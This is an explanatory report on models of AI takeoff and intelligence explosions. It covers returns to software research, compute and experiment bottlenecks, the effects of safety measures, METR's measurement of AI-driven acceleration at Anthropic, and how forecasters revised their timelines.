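*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the earlier model with a more general theory of how progress in one field of research helps others and how economic growth pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Infinite growth is impossible, so the equations must stop describing the world before then. Many researchers now use the AI Futures Model to forecast when AI will reach particular milestones.

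### Returns to software research

Chip factories take years to build, so a takeoff that needed many more chips could hardly be over in months. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether better software alone could cause a fast takeoff. They assume an AI that can do all AI research by itself. Training it takes so much computing power that its developer can then use the same chips to run far more copies of it than there are leading human researchers.

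In earlier work, Davidson roughly calculates how quickly AI researchers could improve software. If 20,000 researchers double software quality every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Even if a doubling takes 100 times as much work by the time AGI arrives, because people have already found the easy improvements, a developer running 100 million AI researchers could do the necessary four million researcher-years in a month or less.

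That would be a sudden burst of progress, but it might fade. Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above one, because each doubling of software quality adds more research capacity than the next doubling requires, and slows down if r is below one.

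Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast software has improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. They found that software had probably improved faster, so r is probably above one. They concluded that the first AI able to do all AI research might produce dramatically better AI within months on the same chips.

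Counting only researchers leaves out other research inputs, such as the chips that run experiments. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) included these chips in their measure of research effort. They estimated that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have each roughly tripled every year, which puts r at about one, the boundary. But estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one of them suggests, the same calculation puts r at about 2.1.

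Small differences around one matter a great deal. Suppose that research effort grows in step with software quality, and that twice as many AIs working at once do twice as much useful research. Each doubling of software then needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but twice as much effort is available per month. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

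At r = 1.2 this is 0.89, and at r = 0.8 it is 1.19. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as good.

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Ten doublings | Ten doublings with half the research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 29 months | 12.3 years | 24.6 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 3.1 years | 6.3 years |

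In practice, a million AIs working at once would often repeat each other's work. If doubling their number makes research only 1.4 times as fast, then at r = 1.2 each doubling of software takes 0.94 times as long as the last instead of 0.89, so progress accelerates more gradually. The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that large groups of AI agents add as much as many people think (Naam, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, 2026). If he is right, r is also lower, because extra effort produces less progress.

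### Which safety measures change the type of takeoff

A safety rule that always takes up half of a developer's research effort makes each doubling take twice as long, as the last column of the table shows, but doesn't change r. At r = 1.2, the tenth doubling still takes only about a third as long as the first, so the rule slows the explosion but doesn't prevent it.

This can still be very valuable. In the example, the tax adds about three years before software becomes 1,000 times as good. Most of the extra time comes early. The first doubling adds six months and the tenth adds only two, so developers would need to adopt the measure well before AI research became very fast. The tax also adds less time if AIs get in each other's way. If twice as many AIs do only 1.4 times as much work, halving their number makes each doubling take 1.4 times as long instead of twice as long.

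A tax that grows with AI's ability can slow progress more than a constant one. Suppose that safety checks take an extra 11 percent of the remaining research effort each time software doubles, perhaps because more capable AI needs more testing. At r = 1.2, this cancels the acceleration, and every doubling takes six months. Over the first ten doublings, the growing tax causes less delay than the constant one because it starts at zero. After twenty doublings, it has caused more delay in total, and the gap keeps widening.

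Breaking the feedback loop has the largest effect. If a law kept AI out of AI research and human effort stayed constant, each doubling at r = 1.2 would take 1.78 times as long as the last. A measure could also change r, for example by steering developers toward a kind of AI that is harder to improve. Lowering r from 1.2 to 0.9 would make progress slow down instead of accelerate, but progress would still accelerate if r fell from 2 to 1.5.

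### Whether experiments need more chips

The idea of a software explosion assumes that a developer can keep improving its AI with a fixed number of chips. But researchers use chips to test their ideas, and a million AIs doing research on the same chips may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and most of the rest on experiments.

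Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the computation that experiments need. If an algorithm needs half as much computation, the same chips can run twice as many tests of it. This benefit holds if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size. If they have to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, experiments need more computation as those models grow, which may cancel out the reduction.

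In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily these companies could replace chips with researchers' work. One version of their model suggested that the two are good substitutes. The other, which accounts for the growing size of the best models, suggested that research needs both. Data on four companies can't show which version is right, so it is still unknown how much a limited supply of chips would slow AI research.

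Whether chips are the bottleneck also affects which safety measures would slow research. In a simple equation, chips and labor have equal weight and substitute for each other as poorly as Davidson assumed tasks do. With 100 times today's labor and the same number of chips, research goes 3.3 times as fast as today. Halving that labor would slow research by only 7 percent, while halving the chips would slow it by 47 percent. If chips are the bottleneck, a rule requiring AI researchers to spend half their time on safety might hardly delay takeoff, unless the safety work also used chips that would otherwise run experiments.

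There may be bottlenecks within the software too. Cunningham and colleagues describe an AI system that depends on two algorithms, of which AI can improve only one. If each accounts for half of the computation, making one infinitely efficient only halves the total. Progress therefore speeds up for a short time and then slows, unless AI learns to improve the other algorithm.

### How long each round takes

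Training a new AI model can take months, even if AI designs it in an afternoon. Most mathematical models of takeoff leave out this delay, since their equations let each improvement help with the next one immediately. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes the delay, and calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time".

Suppose that AI starts at level 1, and that each six-month round of improvement adds the square of the current level. If each improvement helps only from the next round on, AI reaches level 2 after six months, 6 after a year, 42 after 18 months, 1,806 after two years and about 3.3 million after two and a half years. In the usual continuous version of this equation, the level reaches infinity after six months.

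Growth can reach infinity at a definite date only if the length of each round of improvement approaches zero quickly enough. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI could speed up its own training, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. But some steps will always take time, and Forethought expects the time between generations to stop falling at some minimum. The growth rate would then normally rise without ever reaching infinity.

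A waiting period before a developer may use each new model for research raises that floor. In this sense it can change the type of growth, which a constant tax on research effort can't do. The benefit may still be limited, because finite growth can also be alarming, as the example's 3.3-million-fold increase in two and a half years shows. Developers could also respond by making each generation a bigger step, so the wait would slow takeoff most if combined with a limit on the size of each step.

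### Discoveries that need physical tests

Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that no matter how intelligent an AI is, it may have to wait for cells to grow or materials to break before it knows whether an idea works. To test this, Luuk simulated a researcher that chooses ideas, tests them and builds on the ones that succeed. A more intelligent researcher picks good ideas more often, but each test takes just as long.

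A fraction p of the available ideas are good. A researcher with intelligence b (between 0 and 1) deliberately picks a good one with probability b, and otherwise chooses at random. Its chance of success on each try is

b + (1 − b) × p

If b is 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary researcher, the superintelligence makes discoveries 1.7 times as fast when half of the ideas are good, and 8.3 times as fast when only 1 percent are. Its advantage cannot exceed the ratio of their intelligence, which here is nine, however hard the problem is.

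A large advantage also doesn't guarantee fast progress. In the simulations, even a researcher that always made the best choice needed 902 units of time to finish with slow tests, and 9.4 with tests that were 100 times faster. Rules requiring permission for some steps slowed clever researchers the most, because they wasted little time on anything else. With fast digital tests, such rules cut the superintelligence's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

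The limit on the advantage follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. A real superintelligence might think of ideas that no ordinary researcher would try, run many tests at once, or replace a slow test with a good simulation. Luuk also accepts that digital work is much less limited, so the argument gives little reason to expect slow progress in AI software, where the tests are experiments on chips. It gives better reasons to expect delays in new medicines, materials and chip factories, which would slow the changes in the world that Cotra uses to measure takeoff.

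### Whether ideas are getting too hard to find

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that AI's feedback loop is much too weak for an explosion, and estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the last, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and chips, and that progress has shown no sign of accelerating. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff (Lambert, *Lossy self-improvement*, 2026).

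Cunningham and colleagues find a smaller shortfall. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the score by about 4.5 points. With r at one, progress sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double the speed of research, which requires research productivity to rise by about 15 percent per point. They estimate the actual rise at about 9 percent per point, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

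At 9 percent, software that is twice as good makes research only about one and a half times as fast. Without more people or chips, each doubling would then take about a third longer than the last. But if r is 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and 9 percent is enough for an explosion. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

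These numbers describe AI that still works alongside people. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and it could rise further when AI no longer has to wait for a person to do the remaining tasks. Eth and Davidson's argument is about that later stage, when AI can do all of the research. A weak loop today is therefore good evidence that an explosion has not started, but poor evidence about the later stage. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their estimates very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

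The fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't settle whether there will be an explosion either, because r already accounts for it. If ideas didn't get harder to find, each doubling of cumulative effort would produce more doublings of software than the one before. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted a model to recent data and concluded that ideas in AI research probably are getting harder to find. An explosion depends on whether they get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

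Naam's claim about acceleration now looks wrong. Garicano and Imas accept that AI progress has sped up, and in November METR attributed most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder, much as Yudkowsky's reactor example compared each generation of neutrons with the last. Even a steady pace would not have been decisive, because the feedback can become strong enough to amplify itself before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be fast for other reasons, such as a rapid increase in the number of chips.

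### The AI Futures Model

Eth and Davidson's equation counts how many AI researchers the same chips can run, but assumes they don't get any cleverer. Forethought calls the result an explosion of labor and suggests treating it as a lower limit. The AI Futures Project adds improvements in research taste, or skill at choosing experiments.

Its model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. The model extrapolates AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It then estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Companies reach that amount by adding chips and improving algorithms, and AI coding tools speed up the algorithmic improvements.

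In the second stage, progress depends more on research taste and on chips for experiments. For each year's worth of progress at the 2025 pace, the model has AI's taste improve by about three standard deviations of the spread among human researchers, roughly the distance from an average researcher to the best in 700. Better taste gets more progress out of the same experiments, until AI reaches the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

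In the third stage, AI does the research and its taste keeps improving. Suppose that each doubling of effective compute doubles the value of AI's taste m times, while the next doubling of software requires 2^β times as much research. With a fixed number of chips, the length of each doubling then changes by a factor of

2^(β − m)

This has the same form as Eth and Davidson's equation, but the extra speed comes from better choices instead of more copies. If m is greater than β, better taste is enough to make progress accelerate. The chance of this was 38 percent with the values that Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, chose for the December 2025 version. In many of the other runs, AI still reached superintelligence within several years because the supply of chips kept growing.

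Forecasters can study a safety measure by changing one of the model's inputs, such as the number of chips or the amount of research effort, and comparing when AI reaches each milestone. The project estimated how much time various delays would gain in this way.

The dates are very sensitive to how much faster than exponentially the time horizon is assumed to grow in the first stage. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) points out that the Automated Coder could arrive in 2028 or in 2049, depending on this assumption. It argues that time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the question, and favors direct measurements of how much AI speeds up research. Its own model uses such measurements, but doesn't treat taste separately from coding, so it can't predict the speed of takeoff after AI matches the best researchers.

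This uncertainty affects estimates of delay as well as dates. A rule that permanently halved the speed of research would delay the Automated Coder by about two years if it were otherwise two years away, and by about twenty if it were twenty years away.

### Research that is hard to check

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to soon become as good at AI research as the best people, for the same reason it became good at mathematics. In both fields, a computer can check many of the answers, so AI can practice thousands of times. Patel also notes that today's AIs work about ten times as fast as people.

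But some parts of AI research are hard to check. A new training method may raise test scores without making the model more useful, and the developer may find this out only when people use the model for real work. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) builds a variant of the AI Futures Model that separates two research skills. One, called transfer, is finding small experiments whose results still hold in large training runs. AI can practice this because the large run eventually shows whether the small experiment's result held. The other, called validity, is choosing measurements that reflect the purpose of the research.

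In the main version of the model, AI's skill at transfer improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, as in the AI Futures Model, but its skill at validity improves by only half a standard deviation. Top-Expert-Dominating AI then arrives in February 2029. If both skills improve by three standard deviations, it arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. Changing one assumption about hard-to-check research therefore shifts the arrival date by 20 months, even without any safety measures.

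Nobody has measured the figure of half a standard deviation, so the later date is best read as a test of how much this assumption matters. The distinction also makes an uneven takeoff possible. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms, while the broader abilities that most of the economy needs improve much more slowly because the data they require are scarce. Progress inside AI companies would then accelerate sharply, but AI that outperforms the best people at nearly everything could still be years away.

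## Measurements of faster AI research inside companies

If AI has begun to speed up AI research, the effect should appear first inside the companies that build it. In the most thorough attempt to measure this, METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to study records that outsiders don't normally see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025.

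### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team was at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with a combined workload of roughly two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave the team free use of its models. The team saw test scores for unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they neither asked for nor received access to those models.

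Most of the METR team estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or three times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

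So far AI mostly helps people do the research. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

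### From test scores to a rate of progress

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single test is useful for only a short time, because models go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index combines many tests using item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts the capability of models and the difficulty of tests on the same scale. In a simple version,

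share of a test passed = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (capability − difficulty)))

where k is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model passes half of a test whose difficulty equals its capability. Old and new models don't have to take the same tests, provided that enough tests overlap to connect them.

The rate of progress is the slope of a line through the scores of successive models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and put the recent slope at about 29 points a year. METR found that the recent slope is 1.9 times the earlier one, so models must previously have gained about 15 points a year.

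The ratio depends on which models one includes and how one draws the lines. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the ratio rose when METR added recent internal models.

| Method | Recent rate divided by earlier rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | METR |
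| Models from all developers | 1.4 | METR |
| Earlier estimate, without the recent internal models | About 1.7 | Mowshowitz |
| One-time jump with Claude Mythos, then a steeper slope | 1.63 | dprkay |

The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and its low end would mean hardly any acceleration. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

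Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI has points that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for warming. If the scale exaggerates differences between strong models, recent progress will look faster than it was. METR therefore could not have established a doubling from the index alone, and it also relied on other evidence.

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later gains look larger, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

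### Why doubling progress takes more than twice the research labor

If AI doubled what every researcher could do, progress would less than double, because researchers' work is only one input. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from METR's estimate how much AI is helping researchers.

Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from larger training runs. Let a be the share that normally comes from algorithms. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve x times as fast to double the total:

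a × x + (1 − a) = 2, so x = 1 + 1/a

Algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast if they normally provide two-thirds of progress, and three times as fast if they provide half.

Cotra assumes that researchers' labor and chips for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms. If the supply of chips stays fixed, progress in algorithms then rises with the square root of labor. For algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, AI would have to provide the equivalent of researchers working four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new rate. Cotra roughly estimates that AI would currently need to provide the equivalent of researchers working ten times as fast.

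That means the same researchers working ten times as fast, which is worth more than hiring ten times as many.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them, and it may speed them up most on work that contributes little to building the next model.

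The same reasoning explains why a smaller boost can be hard to notice. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Under Cotra's assumption, even if engineering were the only kind of research labor, algorithms would improve √1.6 ≈ 1.26 times as fast. With 70 percent of progress coming from algorithms, overall progress would be 0.7 × 1.26 + 0.3 ≈ 1.18 times as fast.

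Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, and outsiders have usually overestimated the number. If algorithms provide 80 percent of progress, they need to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. That would require about five times the labor, and more as ideas get harder to find.

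Kaplan also says computing power is perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This is compatible with the dominance of algorithms, because finding good ones takes many experiments, which need computing power.

### Other explanations for the speedup

Anthropic may have sped up because it adopted a better training method, not because AI was doing more of the work. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. After METR's report, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* attributed most of this earlier acceleration to OpenAI. Anthropic's trend steepened only in late 2025, by about the same factor. Each company nearly doubled its pace once, so the field as a whole has not become four times as fast.

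Anthropic might have learned to train reasoning models on a large scale later than OpenAI did. This would also fit the lower figure for all developers, since some of them would have sped up before October 2025. A new training method should produce a steeper but straight line, while growing help from AI could bend the line upward. One year of noisy scores is too little to tell the two apart.

Another possible cause is more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is a different thing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power, because otherwise they would have to wait to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which

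software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI doubles a company's effective labor and the company also doubles its research compute, both relative to the earlier trend. Software progress then doubles, but the added compute accounts for 45 percent of the increase (on a logarithmic scale). Tadepalli estimates that counting added compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to below half.

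AI could still be important, since Anthropic may have bought the chips because AI gave it more ideas to test. But if the extra chips were necessary, a limit on research compute could slow progress even if companies kept using AI as much as they liked. Cotra's estimate of the boost to labor would also be too high, because it assumes that chips for experiments did not add to the acceleration.

### What Anthropic withheld

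Readers can't settle these disagreements because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check the analysis. METR's reasons for crediting AI with 80 percent of the acceleration are also mostly hidden.

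Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped, halfway through, a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. Without knowing that division, outsiders can't estimate how much Anthropic might speed up if it moved its safety resources to capabilities. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes three public measures: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the computing power goes.

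In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a companion review, METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible.

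Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company reaches when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

METR had criticized an earlier report for overlooking this kind of acceleration. In May 2026, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all the work, and its team found signs of this that autumn.

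### What outside tests can detect

In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but METR thought it was roughly on trend and probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Testing one model this way provides little evidence about how fast its developer is working on the next.

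METR measures AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

However, a constant doubling time, even a short one, means steady exponential growth. Growth accelerates on this measure only if the doubling time falls. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the earlier doubling time as four months, so the change is small. The new figure also describes public models, while METR's work at Anthropic included unreleased ones.

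The trend seems reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to account for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons are less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raises them by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error as large as the differences between individual testers could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. METR might have given the hardest tasks to its best human testers, which could change the doubling time too, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

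Models did much worse on work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI likewise warns that it found acceleration mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. AI may therefore be speeding up some parts of research while leaving others nearly as slow as before.

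### More code, but not as much more software

Studies of ordinary programmers show that a large gain in one part of a job can lead to a smaller gain in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to about 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But developers who used all these tools started only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more software, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. App stores received more new apps, without a matching rise in downloads.

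People still have to review, combine and distribute the code that AI writes. Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this later human work at 0.25, which means that one is a very poor substitute for the other. In a simple model that gives both equal weight, even unlimited code would increase finished software by a factor of only 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26. Davidson's 2023 model allows a fourfold speedup when AI does half of the tasks. If AI research were as hard to speed up as releasing software, Davidson's model would greatly overestimate the speed of takeoff until AI could do nearly all of the tasks.

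Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck using records from 718 companies. After companies adopted AI agents, their programmers wrote 30 percent more lines of code, but the number of finished tasks and projects did not rise significantly. The data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes.

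By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. Progress on benchmarks had only roughly doubled. The gap between these figures is a good reason not to infer the speed of AI research from the amount of code that AI writes. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate, because METR measured the finished models, which already reflect any delays from review or a shortage of chips.

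Bottlenecks may also ease as companies reorganize around AI. A company can move programmers from writing code to reviewing it, or let AI do more of the reviewing if it trusts AI's reviews. The studies mostly cover the first years of tools that are still improving quickly.

### Whether takeoff has begun

METR's findings are fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up research at one leading company. In that sense, the feedback loop that Good described has started. But the AI Futures Project measures takeoff from the arrival of an Automated Coder, which METR did not report finding. Bostrom defines takeoff as starting only at human-level AI, and models that cannot yet design a useful test of AI seem to fall short of that level.

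AI can also speed up AI research without the speedup growing over time. If Anthropic stays at twice its old rate, it will reach each later milestone in half the time, but its progress will not keep accelerating. To show that the speedup feeds on itself, METR would need to find that the rate keeps rising as AI improves, and the public data cover too few models to show this. Cotra's argument that ideas get harder to find gives some reason to think AI's contribution has been growing anyway, since progress would slow if that contribution stayed constant. Forecasters disagree about how far to extend the trend.

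### Why the effect of safety measures is still unknown

METR compared Anthropic with the same company at an earlier date. Between the two dates, Anthropic hired people, trained better models and gave them to its researchers, and in July it put a new version of its safety policy into effect. Progress might have more than doubled without Anthropic's safety work, if that work used up chips and researchers' time. But progress might have risen less without it, if alignment research made the models reliable enough to do more of the company's work. The public records are consistent with both possibilities.

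To separate these effects, researchers would need a comparison group. Chen and Stratton had one because companies adopted AI agents at different times, so they could compare early adopters with companies that had not adopted yet, assuming both would otherwise have followed similar trends. But only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and they copy each other's methods and compete for the same staff. If a safety measure slowed one of them down, the others might change speed too, so their progress would be a poor estimate of how fast the first company would have moved without the measure.

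The measurements are also too imprecise to detect small delays. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's 14-day waiting period corresponds to about 1.1 points of progress. Epoch AI's 2025 score for Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an uncertainty range almost seven points wide. Epoch AI's index is not identical to Anthropic's, but a 1.1-point difference would be very hard to see in the scores of a few models.

A company could measure how much a new safety check slows its research teams by randomly choosing which teams must complete the check, then comparing how quickly they improve a model on the same task with the same number of chips. This experiment would not measure how competitors respond when the whole company slows down.

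## Forecasts of takeoff and how they have fared

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a model that predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The date moved later in large part because the group's forecasters now expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. Over the next eleven months the group moved its dates earlier three times.

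### From late 2029 to 2027

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The dates for the Automated Coder are medians. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a later and harder milestone, so the last change is bigger than it looks.

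The April change came mostly from faster progress in coding. METR had revised its measurements of AI's time horizon, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up the fast trend that began in 2024. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder, from 80 percent success on tasks that take a person three years to 80 percent success on tasks that take one year. With a constant doubling time of four months, this change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

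By August the forecasters were less happy with time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the arrival of an Automated Coder in May 2028.

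All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs to each method partly by judgment. They were also still very uncertain. Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10 percent chance of arriving before June 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arriving after October 2070.

The November forecast came out five days after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used METR's figures to estimate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. All of them now expected SAR in 2027, whereas in August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent.

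These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so they estimate how fast companies could go. The forecasters want companies to go slower.

### A speedup the model had almost ruled out

Less than three months before METR's report, the chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026 was under 4 percent in Kokotajlo's version of the model, and the other forecasters' versions were even less aggressive. The speedup was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although most other measures of progress were behind the scenario. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

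They then kept only the model's runs that matched the new estimate, and the median date for SAR in those runs was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the runs to match a speedup of 1.2 in May.

This filtering treats the 1.7 as certain, although METR's own range was wide. Suppose, for illustration, that a report like METR's is three times as likely if the true speedup is at least 1.7 as if it is smaller. Someone who gave a speedup that large a 4 percent chance should then raise it only to about 11 percent, and conclude that METR's estimate was probably too high. The forecasters instead decided that their model had been wrong. That is reasonable when the model is fairly new, but a model they think is wrong is a poor basis for a date, even after filtering.

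Simpler methods gave later dates. Extending recent progress in research taste linearly gave July or September 2027, while extending the trend in Anthropic staff's self-reported speedup gave mid-2028. Several of these methods use data from Anthropic, so if that data is misleading, those forecasts will all be wrong.

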